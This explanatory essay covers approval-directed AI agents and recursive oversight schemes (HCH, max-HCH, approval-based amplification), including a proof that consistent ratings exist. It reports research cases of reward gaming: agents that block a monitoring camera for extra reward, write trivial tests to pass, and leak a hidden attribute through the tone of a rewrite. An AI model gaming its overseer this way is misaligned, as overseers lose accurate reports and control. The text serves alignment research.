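# Overseers who consult the agent they are rating: the regress, whether it is well defined, and when its judgments are useful

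## The agent that acts on approval, and why its overseer needs help

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them would want. Much of this work relies on an overseer, a person who judges what a system does or proposes to do. Oversight works as long as the overseer can tell good proposals from bad ones, which gets harder as the system becomes more capable than the overseer. To address this, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested in December 2014 that an overseer rating an agent's action could put questions to a new instance of the same agent. But that instance needs an overseer too, who may consult a further instance, and so on without end. This regress is the source of most of the proposal's theoretical interest and much of the trouble with it.

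The remedy belongs to a design that Christiano had published on 1 December 2014 in *Approval directed agents*. In this design, a human called Hugh oversees an AI agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating R(a), between 0 and 1, that Hugh would give each available action a if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[R(a)], where E is an average over everything Arthur does not know about Hugh's answer.

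Hugh may never hear of the action. In the easiest case Christiano considers, Arthur contains a question-answering system that can assign a probability to any English sentence. Arthur goes through the possible actions and uses the system to predict what number Hugh would give each one if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

Most designs for capable AI agents are instead goal-directed. A goal-directed agent starts from an outcome and looks for actions that bring it about, including actions that nobody would have thought of. In chess, it would make moves that win, whereas Arthur makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Rohin Shah, summarising the idea in his Alignment Newsletter (2018), remarked that a player who always makes the move Hugh most approves of probably still loses to Garry Kasparov.

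Christiano thought a weaker agent might be worth having, mainly because goals are hard to get right. To check a goal for a very powerful agent, an overseer would have to evaluate whole futures, while Hugh has to evaluate only one action. Mistakes should also do less harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates proposals carelessly, Christiano expects the agent to behave carelessly and somebody to notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error. He argued this from intuition in 2014, with no experiments to support it.

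One could object that "get high ratings" is itself a goal. The answer turns on time. Arthur does not choose today's action in order to raise tomorrow's ratings; it compares today's actions by the rating each would get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper that cites Christiano's 2014 design as a similar conceptual target, make the difference exact. An agent under ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, maximises the reward for its present action plus the expected sum of all its later rewards. Their agent maximises only r_I + r_A, both for the present action. Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Any foresight the training rewards has to come in through r_A, which means through the overseer. (An action could still sway the overseer who merely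 reads its description, a danger that this change of objective leaves in place.)

### The weaker of the two sets the limit

If the foresight comes from the overseer, the agent cannot be much more far-sighted than he is. Christiano says the quality of Arthur's decisions depends on the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both. If Arthur is clever enough to predict exactly what Hugh will say, it does what Hugh would have told it to do, and any further intelligence doesn't improve its decisions.

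Some of this is less bad than it sounds, because Hugh's ability depends on how much time and help he has. Most actions only need a rating from a predicted Hugh, who can spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second and can have powerful computers and a staff of assistants. Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a machine that consults a person on, say, 0.001% of decisions, chosen at random, and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have said. One overseer could then oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day.

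Hugh can also rate smaller steps, such as a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, rather than its final move. A system that makes billions of such choices a second, each as good as a thoughtful Hugh could make, might play far better than Hugh. So the minimum applies to each rated decision, but a machine built from many approved decisions can exceed it.

This problem remains wherever Hugh cannot follow the proposal at all. *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (2026), an essay that keeps the approval idea but rejects Christiano's later programme for building such agents, gives a good example. An AI system inventing new nanotechnology considers whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The present-day human supervisor does not know what the words mean, so even an accurate prediction of his opinion is useless.

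The experiments of Farquhar and colleagues show both what a limited overseer can achieve and the drawbacks of its limits. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that wrote correct but trivial tests, passed them, and did badly on a separate set of good tests. The agent trained on one step at a time, with the same rewards, scored lower on its own tests but higher on the good ones. A crude overseer was enough in this case, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a plausible reason: an overseer withholds high marks from easily exploited tests simply because they don't look very useful, whether or not he sees the exploit.

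The drawback of this method shows more clearly in a toy world where an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. The researchers varied the quality of the overseer's foresight by adding noise to it. With good foresight, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the job. With noisy foresight, the agent had to plan further ahead itself to perform well, and agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in both boxes for a double reward. Even with a lot of noise, there was a planning horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating. But the less the overseer can foresee, the more the designers have to rely on the agent's own planning, which they were trying to avoid. A grid with two boxes is far simpler than a real deployment, but the paper's real-world example suggests the same problem. The Go program AlphaGo played a move, "Move 37",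 that baffled top players before they understood it was brilliant. According to the paper, its method would find such a move difficult or impossible to reach, since no human overseer saw the move's merit in advance.

If the overseer waits to see how an action turns out before rating it, he can bring back behaviour that rating by foresight had removed. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in a task where a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. They had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. When they scored each rewrite by letting a frozen model decide on it and looking at the result, the agent learned to convey the nationality through the tone of the rewrite. If this holds more generally, an overseer who wants a more capable agent has to become better at judging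 actions in advance, because he cannot safely rely on outcomes instead.

### How good a judge, and where to find one

Christiano writes in *Abstract approval-direction* that an overseer must know everything an AI system knows, "and nothing more", to rate the system's action well enough to guide it. He illustrates this with a choice between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond.

Suppose Arthur's evidence makes box A 70% likely to be the right one. If Hugh doesn't have that evidence, he rates each box 0.5, which gives Arthur no basis for choosing. If Hugh has the evidence and has thought about it as long as Arthur has, he rates box A 0.7, and Arthur takes it. If Hugh also opens both boxes, he would rate the right one 1 and the other 0. This doesn't change Arthur's choice, because Arthur still doesn't know which box is right and expects a rating of 0.7 for box A.

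It can even do harm if Hugh rates clumsily. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge. Arthur's evidence suggests a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and Arthur believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives. Christiano advises Hugh to reward what was sensible given what Arthur knew, and to make the ratings reflect the stakes, with a very bad mark for driving onto a bridge that falls and a small deduction for needless caution. If the fatal crossing gets 0 and both a safe crossing and a justified refusal get 1, Arthur stays put only when the deduction for needless caution is less than about 0.01.

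So Hugh has to keep up with Arthur. This is much easier than evaluating the future of the universe, but it gets harder over time because the goal is to build better and better Arthurs. The post of 1 December already hinted at how Arthur could help. It might advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, help him in real time, or take over as overseer of its own successor.

On 21 December 2014 Christiano turned the hint into a proposal, which he called bootstrapping. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself. That agent, given time, can oversee one that is smarter again. This continues until the available technology, rather than the overseer, limits the agents.

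The whole sequence depends on the first step, in which the overseer makes up for lower intelligence by taking more time. A club chess player with a free afternoon may well be able to judge a move that a somewhat stronger player chose in a minute, but it is harder to believe that the club player could judge a world champion's move. The word "slightly" therefore matters, because a single gap that extra time cannot bridge would stall the sequence. Shah thought the proposal opened up a new space of solutions, in which overseer and agent start small and grow together, provided that the agent has no information hidden from the overseer. In a later version of the design, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano wrote that as far as he knew nobody had studied this bootstrapping process.

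### A chain that nobody has to run

Christiano's version of the scheme needs only a careful definition of a rating, rather than a long series of separate projects in which engineers build an agent, appoint it as an overseer, and then build the next one. The rating of any action a that Arthur could take is the number Hugh would give if someone asked him about a instead of letting Arthur carry it out.

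The request for a rating replaces the action, so Hugh judges a proposal, with no results to look at. Every action has a rating in this sense, including the great majority that nobody ever shows him. In the imagined scene, Hugh is at his desk with his usual tools, including Arthur, so he can ask Arthur for help with the rating. The instance of Arthur that he asks follows the same rule and gives the answer that Hugh would rate highest, and the Hugh who figures in *that* rating can ask Arthur too.

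A little notation makes the loop visible. Write H(a, X) for the rating Hugh arrives at when he considers action a with the assistant X at his side. Write Arthur[R] for the agent that does whatever has the highest expected rating according to R. The proposal then comes to a single line:

R(a) = H(a, Arthur[R]), for every action a.

R appears on both sides of the definition, but the definition is complete as soon as someone writes it down. Every level has the same overseer, the same question and the same kind of assistant, so no engineer has to decide later who oversees the five-hundredth consultation. This is why Christiano could say that the designers have, in principle, "defined the entire infinite regress before Arthur takes his first action".

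If the regress were actually carried out, Arthur would have to wait for a real rating from Hugh before answering, Hugh would have to wait for a real answer from another Arthur before rating, and nobody would ever get a reply. A short description of the regress doesn't show that it ends, just as a two-line function that calls itself may stop after three rounds or never. The proposal avoids the endless wait because Arthur only *predicts* ratings, and a prediction takes a finite time even if the thing predicted refers to further predictions.

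Christiano expected a slow start because an untrained Arthur is a poor assistant, so Hugh's first ratings are more or less his own. Hugh rates a random sample of the proposed actions, and Arthur learns from the ratings. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* treats this procedure as a stricter form of ordinary supervised learning. As Arthur improves, Hugh and Arthur together become a better judge of the next actions. Christiano later abstracted the recursion into definitions that he named HCH and max-HCH. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) lists a descendant of the idea called approval-based amplification, in which a model learns to maximise the approval of a strengthened version of itself.

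The regress can be well defined and still not work, so there are three separate questions to answer. The first is whether the line defines anything. It is an equation with its unknown on both sides, so it may have one solution, many or none, depending on how Hugh uses the advice he gets. The second is whether training can reach a solution if there is one. Arthur learns from a finite number of ratings, and Hugh makes the early ones with the help of a bad assistant, so Arthur could settle somewhere else or never settle. The third is whether the ratings are any good. If Hugh ignored all advice and gave every action 0.5, his ratings would be the only solution to the equation, and the simplest learner would pick them up within minutes, but they would be useless.

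## One consultation, step by step

Suppose Hugh owns a bakery, and Arthur proposes to send a flour mill a signed contract with three clauses. Under clause 1, the bakery pays each invoice within 30 days. Under clause 2, the contract runs to 31 December and then renews for a year, unless the bakery gives notice at least 90 days before that date. Under clause 3, the mill may set a new price for the coming year if it announces the price at least 60 days before 31 December.

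Arthur has to estimate the rating Hugh would give to sending the contract. This hypothetical Hugh sits at his desk with the contract, and someone has asked him for a number from 0 to 1. He isn't a lawyer, so he opens three conversations, each with a new instance of Arthur, pastes one clause into each, and asks whether it could harm a small bakery.

In the conversation about clause 2, this instance of Arthur can only reply. A reply is an action, so the instance follows the same rule that Arthur follows for the contract. It estimates how Hugh would rate each possible reply and gives the one with the highest expected rating. A bare "no" might get 0.4, and "yes, refuse to sign" might get 0.2. "Only if you miss the deadline: to leave, you must give notice by 2 October" might get 0.9, so the instance gives that reply.

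The 0.9 is an estimate of what another Hugh would say. That Hugh rates the proposed reply as an answer to the question about clause 2, rather than rating a contract. He can ask for help too. He might not trust himself to count back 90 days from New Year's Eve, for example, and ask a new instance of Arthur for the date. It replies "2 October" because it predicts that this reply will get the highest rating from a Hugh whose only task is to judge an answer about a date. This last Hugh can check the date on a calendar in a minute, so he consults nobody and this branch of the consultation ends.

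The Hugh who is rating the contract now has three replies. Clause 1 is harmless, clause 2 is fine if he remembers 2 October, and clause 3 gives the mill until 1 November to announce a new price. Each reply is accurate, but by putting them together he notices that the bakery has to decide whether to leave a month before the mill has to announce its price, which none of the replies mentions. He gives 0.3 to sending the contract and would give 0.9 to asking the mill for an earlier announcement. If Arthur predicts all this correctly, it asks for the earlier date, even though the real Hugh may be baking the whole time and never hear about any of this.

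### What passes between them

The participants exchange only text. The instance working on clause 2 gets a question and whatever Hugh attaches. It has everything Arthur learned in training, but it hasn't seen the other two clauses or conversations, so it could not have warned Hugh about the price. Hugh could have attached the whole contract, and with three clauses he probably should have. With three thousand clauses, attaching it all would help little, because the Hugh who rates the reply has only a few hours to read.

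Ought, a research organisation that has run experiments on such schemes, describes one way around this limit in its survey of them, *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A worker can pass on a pointer, a label that stands for a piece of text, without reading or copying the text, and a worker further down can open only the part that matters. Each worker in the survey has 15 minutes. Without pointers, the workers could not sort a list of a million items, because nobody could get the list to the first worker. Ought also gives each worker a budget of further consultations to share out. If Hugh had twelve, he might allow four for each clause and keep whatever the helpers don't use. Christiano's 2014 proposal has no such budget.

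The Hugh who asked receives the reply in words, without its rating. The 0.9 was used to select the reply on clause 2, and the proposal has no step that passes the number on to him. He therefore can't tell an excellent reply from the best of several poor ones unless he asks about that too. Only the rating he gives at the end affects what happens to the contract.

If Hugh had to wait while his helpers worked, everyone below him would have to finish within his few hours, which would defeat the purpose of having helpers. Ought's survey finds it cleanest to assume that each answer arrives instantly, which causes no problem in an imagined consultation. With real people, its preferred solution is to stop the clock whenever someone asks a question and have a different worker continue from the notes when the answer arrives.

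Arthur predicts the final rating from the ratings it has learned from, without playing out these scenes one by one. If every Hugh asked three questions and the chain went ten levels deep, playing them out would take 88,572 consultations for a single rating. The Hugh in the example chooses the questions and combines the answers, as he would in a real consultation, but Arthur's prediction replaces the work below him. An Arthur with little training may predict that Hugh approves of the contract, because it hasn't learned that he compares deadlines.

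### Forwarding a question and splitting it

In this example, Hugh helped by breaking a hard question into easier ones and by noticing something when the answers came back. It is less obvious what happens if he does neither. Richard Kennaway raised this in a comment on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a post about a closely related scheme in which every helper is a perfect simulation of Hugh. Kennaway argued that if the real Hugh deals with a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh must do the same. If the real Hugh doesn't ask, the machine goes unused. If some Hugh far down the chain does answer by himself, what makes him different from the one above him?

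Imagine a Hugh who copies "How good is it to send this contract?" into a new conversation and adopts whatever number comes back. The instance he asks looks for the reply that Hugh would rate highest. But the Hugh who rates the reply also passes his question on, by asking another instance how good the reply is, and copies the answer. However far down one follows this chain, nobody reads clause 2. (The definition doesn't settle on a number either, since any number would be consistent with a Hugh who copies it.)

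Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that a Hugh who forwards questions unchanged builds "an infinite tower that never does any work". Vaniver proposed that Hugh answer every question he can and split any that is too complicated into parts, which he sends off separately. This also answers Kennaway's question about the Hugh at the end of the chain, who is the same man with the same habits but has received an easier question. He can read a calendar even if he can't judge a contract at a glance, and he doesn't need to know how far down the chain he is.

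Vaniver illustrated the method with a mathematical conjecture. Hugh can't prove it directly, but he could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he sends each lemma to a copy of himself. The copy working on A may need three smaller lemmas, one of which has an easy proof. The method can be wasteful, because copies in different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times. It can also loop, if A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. To handle loops, Vaniver suggested that Hugh could give each copy a record of the questions still open above it, and that a copy could report back that it had made no progress.

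Kennaway accepted that this solves the problem, provided that Hugh only asks questions that are "smaller" than his own in some well-ordered sense, so that they can't keep getting smaller forever. But he doubted that it was worth much. He replied that even if the machine were faster than Hugh, it would only give the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, but sooner.

Kennaway is about right for the bakery's contract, where Hugh could have found the problem himself in a free evening with a calendar. But speed can determine whether Hugh gets an answer at all. A contract with three thousand clauses has about 4.5 million pairs to check for conflicts. At five minutes a pair, that would take Hugh more than 180 years of full-time work. Kennaway's objection also depends on the helpers being copies of Hugh. The 2014 proposal uses instances of Arthur, which may find replies that Hugh would not think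 of however long he tried.

### Copies, predictors and maximisers

Christiano called the version with copies HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hugh has a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how he would answer it if he had the machine. When he asks about clause 2, he gets what he would have written if someone had sent him clause 2 and let him use the machine. HCH involves no rating and no search for the best reply.

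HCH is an ideal. Christiano called it his best way to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he thought it had plenty of problems. He had described the idea before it had that name, in a post quoted in *Epistemology of HCH*, an essay on how researchers use the concept. In that post, he defined his considered judgment about a question as what he would say after a few days' work, with access to an oracle that reports his considered judgment about any other question. According to the essay, it is also useful to study HCH as a model of computation, like a Turing machine, to learn what sorts of problems it could solve, although HCH can't be specified formally in full because almost every step depends on a human.

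Since nobody can build a perfect imitation of Hugh, Christiano also defined HCHᴾ, which is what an algorithm P predicts a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Suppose P is bad at dates and wrongly gives the deadline in clause 2 as 12 October. The predicted Hugh gets his dates from P, so a correct prediction of his answer may include the wrong date. If P had to predict the ideal HCH instead, the correct prediction would be the answer of a Hugh whose helpers are perfect copies.

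Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions than P's direct attempt at HCH, but to be easier to implement. One reason it would be easier is that engineers can let a real Hugh consult P and record what he says, but they can't do the same for HCH. Rafael Harth, in another comment on Christiano's post, described HCHᴾ as the limit of a sequence of levels that starts with P's prediction of an unaided human. Each further level needs a new round of training, so engineers could never complete the sequence.

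Christiano's third definition, max-HCH, replaces imitation with reinforcement learning. For a reinforcement learning algorithm A, max-HCH is A's output when A maximises the evaluation of a human who has consulted max-HCH. So the reply about clause 2 is the one Hugh would score highest with the same kind of help, even if he could not have written it. The reply might cite a court ruling he has never heard of, or it might be persuasive but wrong. A helper that maximises Hugh's score therefore has different incentives from one that imitates him.

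This is the variant that matches the 2014 proposal. An instance of Arthur looks for the reply about clause 2 that Hugh would rate highest, not the one he would give himself. The Hugh who does the rating can consult Arthur too, as the equation R(a) = H(a, Arthur[R]) describes. To maximise Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to predict him, as HCHᴾ does, but it predicts his verdict on a reply rather than the reply itself.

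Max-HCH is also easy to confuse with an agent that maximises the score HCH would give. In max-HCH, the Hugh who scores the reply on clause 2 is helped by another maximiser, while in the alternative he is helped by perfect copies of himself. An earlier wording of the post, Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, describes the alternative as essentially abstract approval-direction. Christiano thought the alternative much more likely than max-HCH to produce good actions, but nobody can supply a score from HCH, so engineers can't train such an agent by conventional methods. For max-HCH they need only the real Hugh and whatever Arthur they have at the time.

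Christiano kept max-HCH as an option because of how capable it might be. By definition, no buildable version can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. He didn't know whether any would be *as* capable, but his intuition was that max-HCH probably could be and HCHᴾ probably couldn't.

### Going back to the same helper

All the helpers so far answer once and then disappear. Christiano later extended the definition to what he called "strong HCH", and researchers now call the original "weak HCH". As Ought describes it, strong HCH lets Hugh send follow-up messages to a helper and give helpers access to one another.

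Creating a helper gives Hugh a pointer to it, say @1. When he sends a message to @1, he gets a reply and a second pointer, @2, to the helper as it is after the exchange. If the helper has studied clause 2, he can use @2 to tell it that the mill may announce its price as late as 1 November and ask whether that changes its answer, without explaining the clause again. @1 still works, so he can use it to put a different question to the helper as it was before his first message. He can also send @2 to the helper on clause 3, which can then ask the clause 2 helper about the deadline directly. Nobody can return a real person to an earlier state of mind, so for experiments with people Ought suggests that different workers handle the messages, each relying on the same written record.

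Strong HCH could make Hugh's consultation much better, because he would no longer be the only one who could notice that the clauses conflict. It could also tempt him to stop splitting questions. If Arthur already understands contracts better than Hugh does, Hugh might give all three clauses to one instance and keep telling it to think again. He would then be having one long conversation with a capable machine, and could no longer check its work in small pieces.

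Weak and strong HCH differ in what a helper remembers and whom it can talk to, so in principle either could use copies or maximisers. The 2014 proposal mentions only a new instance of Arthur for each consultation and doesn't discuss follow-ups. Its nearest match is therefore max-HCH with helpers that answer once.

### Training by imitation and training by approval

Engineers would also train a copy differently from a maximiser. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. In imitative amplification, the engineers train M to imitate Amp(M), then repeat this with the improved M. Hugh would write an answer about clause 2 with the current model's help, and the model would learn to produce that answer without him. According to Hubinger, this leads to HCH in the limit of infinite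 data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

In approval-based amplification, M writes the answer and Amp(M) rates it. The limit is then generally a different tree, in which humans alternate with models. A model maximises the approval of a human, who consults another model, which maximises the approval of another human, and so on. The consultation about the contract has this structure, but the models lower in Hubinger's tree come from earlier in training, while the 2014 definition has the same Arthur at every level. The two agree only if training converges.

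Hubinger thought it would be quite difficult to guarantee that the alternating, approval-based tree is safe, and much harder than for HCH. HCH consists entirely of humans, whom the designers can choose and instruct. The alternating tree is full of models, each trained to get approval from a different part of the tree below it. Guaranteeing its safety would require knowing how such models behave, including whether they game the ratings.

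Approval has its own advantage if people are better at recognising good ideas than at having them. Hugh might never have thought to compare the deadlines in clauses 2 and 3, but he would see the problem as soon as a reply pointed it out. Imitation can't give him that reply unless some Hugh in the tree thinks of it. The advantage shrinks if the ratings reward ideas that only sound good. Hubinger warned that if such ideas are slow to fail, approval could look better than it is for a long time.

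Hubinger also mentions a way to recover HCH from approval. Hugh writes his own answer about clause 2 before he sees Arthur's, then rates Arthur's by how close it comes to his. Arthur therefore gets the highest rating by giving the answer Hugh has already written. This removes the reward for a persuasive falsehood, but an answer much better than Hugh's also gets a poor rating, so the designers would lose approval's main advantage.

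### Whether every computing step needs approval

Christiano's design has another source of regress besides the consultations. To predict a rating, Arthur must decide what to calculate. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano considered the worry that this would bring goals back in, since Arthur might choose a calculation because it would improve its predictions. He proposed that approval should guide these internal decisions too. While working on clause 2, Arthur would look up a calendar because Hugh would rate looking it up highly.

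Christiano thought this might be safer than maximising Hugh's ratings. Hugh will rate some replies highly by mistake, and a maximiser might find and use them. An agent whose internal steps also needed approval would not try to exploit his errors, because Hugh wouldn't approve of the steps involved in doing so.

But if the agent must predict a rating before looking up the calendar, that prediction requires further calculation, and each part of the calculation would seem to need its own rating. Christiano answers that approval stops making sense for low-level steps. A program moves data from one register to another because that is its next instruction. It can't first work out whether Hugh would approve, since working that out also involves moving data between registers. Goal-directed programs also carry out their individual instructions without checking whether each one serves the goal.

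Approval is used when someone chooses the program or a rule of thumb for it to follow. Christiano gave an example from his own programming, a function that used a simple heuristic to pick one of two methods for the next step of an optimisation. The heuristic performed only moderately well. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice. That model would make choices he approved of without reasoning about approval.

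The regress of internal steps therefore ends in the program's code, whatever Hugh does. The chain of consultations, however, can run through any number of Hughs and Arthurs, even if every Arthur runs ordinary code. It ends only when a Hugh can rate what is in front of him without asking anyone else.

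## Whether the regress defines any ratings at all

Some chains of consultation, like the three lemmas that depend on one another in a circle, never reach a Hugh who can answer alone. The regress may still define answers if some set of answers fits together. Suppose x = y/2 + 1 and y = x/2 + 1. Anyone who tries to work out y before x, and x before y, will never finish, but x = 2 and y = 2 satisfy both equations. The regress defines ratings if its own equation has a solution like this.

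### Christiano's equation for considered judgment

Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment*, on Arbital, sets up the problem for the version of the scheme in which the helpers give Hugh's own answers. Questions and answers are computer files of at most one gigabyte. J is a function that takes a question and immediately returns an answer. Hugh has a few days to answer a question Q. He can write programs, run experiments, talk to a friend and call J on any question before writing down his answer. R[J] is the function that maps each question to the answer Hugh would write if he could call J. Hugh and his surroundings start out the same every time, so his answer depends only on Q and J.

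If J returns an empty file every time, R[J] is Hugh working alone. If J is well informed, R[J] should be even better informed, because Hugh can add his own work to J's answers. Christiano therefore thinks of R[J] as, in some sense, an improved J. This is true only if Hugh uses the answers sensibly, which the definition doesn't require. When J = R[J], further thought changes none of the answers, and J gives Hugh's considered judgment.

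Ordinary step-by-step reasoning is a special case of the equation. To answer "Does White win from this position?", Hugh can go through White's moves, call J on each resulting position, and say yes if any of them wins. Hugh can judge checkmate without J, and if J is right about the later positions, R[J] is right about this one. Hugh can do long calculations the same way, by carrying out one step and asking J for the result of the rest. But the equation also covers questions that depend on each other in a circle, so that there is no final case to work back from.

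Christiano says that, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, at least one randomised J always satisfies the equation. This is correct for his set-up, but it depends on several conditions that he mentions only in passing. Without them, the claim fails for some Hughs.

### What Brouwer's theorem needs

By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous function that maps a compact, convex set to itself leaves at least one point where it is. In n-dimensional space, a set is compact if it has a finite extent and includes its own boundary, and convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. In one dimension, the theorem means that an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal.

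To apply the theorem, we can write J as a table with a row for each question and a column for each answer. Each entry is the probability that J gives that answer to that question, so each row adds up to 1. Any weighted average of two such tables is another such table, so the set of tables is convex. The set is also compact, and R maps it to itself.

It remains to check that R is continuous. Suppose Hugh makes at most k calls, and J draws each reply independently. The probability of any sequence of replies and coin flips by Hugh is a product of at most k entries of J, multiplied by the probability of the flips. The probability that Hugh writes a given answer is the sum of these products over all the sequences that lead to it, so it is a polynomial in the entries of J and therefore continuous. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) use the same fact about programs that make a bounded number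 of calls in *Reflective Oracles*.

Suppose Hugh answers a yes-or-no question by calling J on that same question twice, then answering "yes" if both replies are "no", and "no" otherwise. If J always gives the same answer, Hugh gives the opposite one, so no J with a fixed answer satisfies the equation. If J instead says "yes" with probability x, both replies are "no" with probability (1 − x)². The equation becomes x = (1 − x)², and the solution is about 0.38. Christiano's claim covers Hughs who use unreasonable procedures like this one.

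The limit on calls is just as necessary. If Hugh makes N calls and answers "yes" only when all N replies are "no", J matches him when its probability of saying "yes" is 0.5 for one call, about 0.17 for ten and about 0.03 for a hundred. Without the limit, Hugh could keep calling until he hears a "yes" and then answer "no". If J has any chance of saying "yes", Hugh eventually hears it and answers "no" for certain, which doesn't match J. If J never says "yes", Hugh never answers. So no J matches Hugh. This can't happen in Christiano's set-up, because Hugh has only a few days and a computer of finite speed.

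The limit on the size of an answer also matters. Suppose Hugh responds to "Name a whole number" by calling J on the same question and adding 1. If there were no largest number, J could never answer 0, because Hugh always adds 1. Then it could never answer 1 either, or 2, and so on, so no answer would be possible. The gigabyte limit gives the equation a solution, though not a very helpful one. If Hugh writes the largest number that fits whenever he runs out of room, that number is the only consistent answer. A limit on the number of *questions* is mostly a convenience, because infinite-dimensional versions of the theorem allow infinitely many questions as long as each has finitely many answers.

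Christiano also specifies that Hugh uses J as a black box, which he can call but can't look inside. If Hugh could read the exact probability x that J says "yes", and answered "no" when x was at least 0.5 and "yes" otherwise, no value of x would be consistent. Calling J 1,001 times and opposing the majority wouldn't have the same effect. His chance of answering "yes" would drop steeply but continuously as x passed 0.5, so x = 0.5 would still be a solution. Engineers can often read the probabilities that a language model gives to its possible replies, and Brouwer's theorem doesn't guarantee a solution for an overseer who acts on those figures.

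### The contrary overseer

Approval causes a break of this kind even if Hugh sees only Arthur's replies, because Arthur picks the reply with the highest expected rating. If "yes" has an expected rating of 0.501 and "no" has 0.500, Arthur always says "yes", but lowering the rating of "yes" by 0.002 makes it always say "no". An arbitrarily small change in the ratings can therefore reverse both Arthur's reply and the ratings of any Hugh who relies on it, so Brouwer's theorem no longer applies.

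A contrary overseer turns this into a contradiction. Hugh has to rate "yes" and "no" as replies to some question, and he puts the question to a new instance of Arthur. He then gives the instance's answer a 0 and the other answer a 1. If Arthur always says "yes", "no" gets the higher rating, and if Arthur always says "no", "yes" does. In both cases Arthur breaks its rule of choosing the higher-rated answer.

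Now let Arthur say "yes" with probability p. The expected rating of "yes" is then 1 − p, and the expected rating of "no" is p.

| Chance that Arthur says "yes" | Expected rating of "yes" | Expected rating of "no" | Replies with the top rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | "yes" |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | "yes" |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | both |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | "no" |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | "no" |

Arthur can obey its rule only by choosing its reply with a fair coin, because then neither reply would get it a higher rating. Christiano makes a similar remark about pure prediction in *Implementing our considered judgment*, where he says that a predictor asked to predict what it won't predict would give a uniform distribution.

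The odds don't have to be even. Suppose Hugh rates "yes" as before but always rates "no" 0.25. The ratings tie when 1 − p = 0.25, so Arthur has to say "yes" three times in four. Both replies then have a rating of 0.25, and nobody could work out Arthur's odds from the ratings alone.

The equation R(a) = H(a, Arthur[R]) does not determine what Arthur does when ratings tie, because several agents then fit the description "the agent that does whatever has the highest expected rating". If engineers break ties with a fixed rule, such as always saying "no", the contrary overseer has no consistent ratings. Christiano's claim in Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* that the designers have defined the whole regress in advance therefore needs a condition. Arthur must be free to randomise among equally rated replies, and a solution must specify the probabilities he uses as well as the ratings.

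### Kakutani's theorem and the tied ratings

With that proviso, a solution always exists if there are finitely many questions and replies and a limit on calls. The proof adapts a standard argument from game theory to Hugh and Arthur, and is not a result Christiano published. It uses Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to functions whose value at each point is a set of points.

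Lean's *Kakutani fixed-point theorem*, an entry in a catalogue of mathematical problems, gives the exact conditions. Let K be a non-empty, compact and convex set in d-dimensional space, and let F assign to each point x of K a non-empty, closed and convex subset F(x) of K. F must also be upper hemicontinuous, which here means that if points x₁, x₂, … in K approach x, and points yₙ chosen from each F(xₙ) approach y, then y belongs to F(x). Under these conditions, some x in K belongs to F(x).

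For Arthur, a point is a policy π, a table of the probability of each reply to each question. Let h(q, a, π) be the expected rating of reply a to question q when Hugh can make at most k calls to instances that follow π. For the same reason as J, h is a polynomial in the entries of π, so it is continuous. Let F(π) be the set of policies that give only top-rated replies when Hugh's helpers follow π.

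F(π) is never empty, because a finite list of ratings always has a highest one. It is closed and convex, because it contains exactly the policies that give zero probability to every reply rated below the top, and averaging two such policies keeps those zeros. For upper hemicontinuity, suppose the policies πₙ approach π, and policies σₙ from F(πₙ) approach σ. If σ sometimes gives reply a, then so does σₙ once n is large enough, so a is top-rated under πₙ. Since h is continuous, a is still top-rated under π, possibly in a tie. So σ belongs to F(π). By Kakutani's theorem, some policy π* belongs to F(π*), and the numbers h(q, a, π*) are a consistent set of ratings.

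For the contrary overseer, F contains only "always yes" when p is below 0.5, only "always no" when p is above 0.5, and every policy when p is 0.5. On a graph, this is a step that includes its vertical segment, which the diagonal crosses. A fixed rule for ties would remove all of that segment except one endpoint, and the diagonal would pass through the gap.

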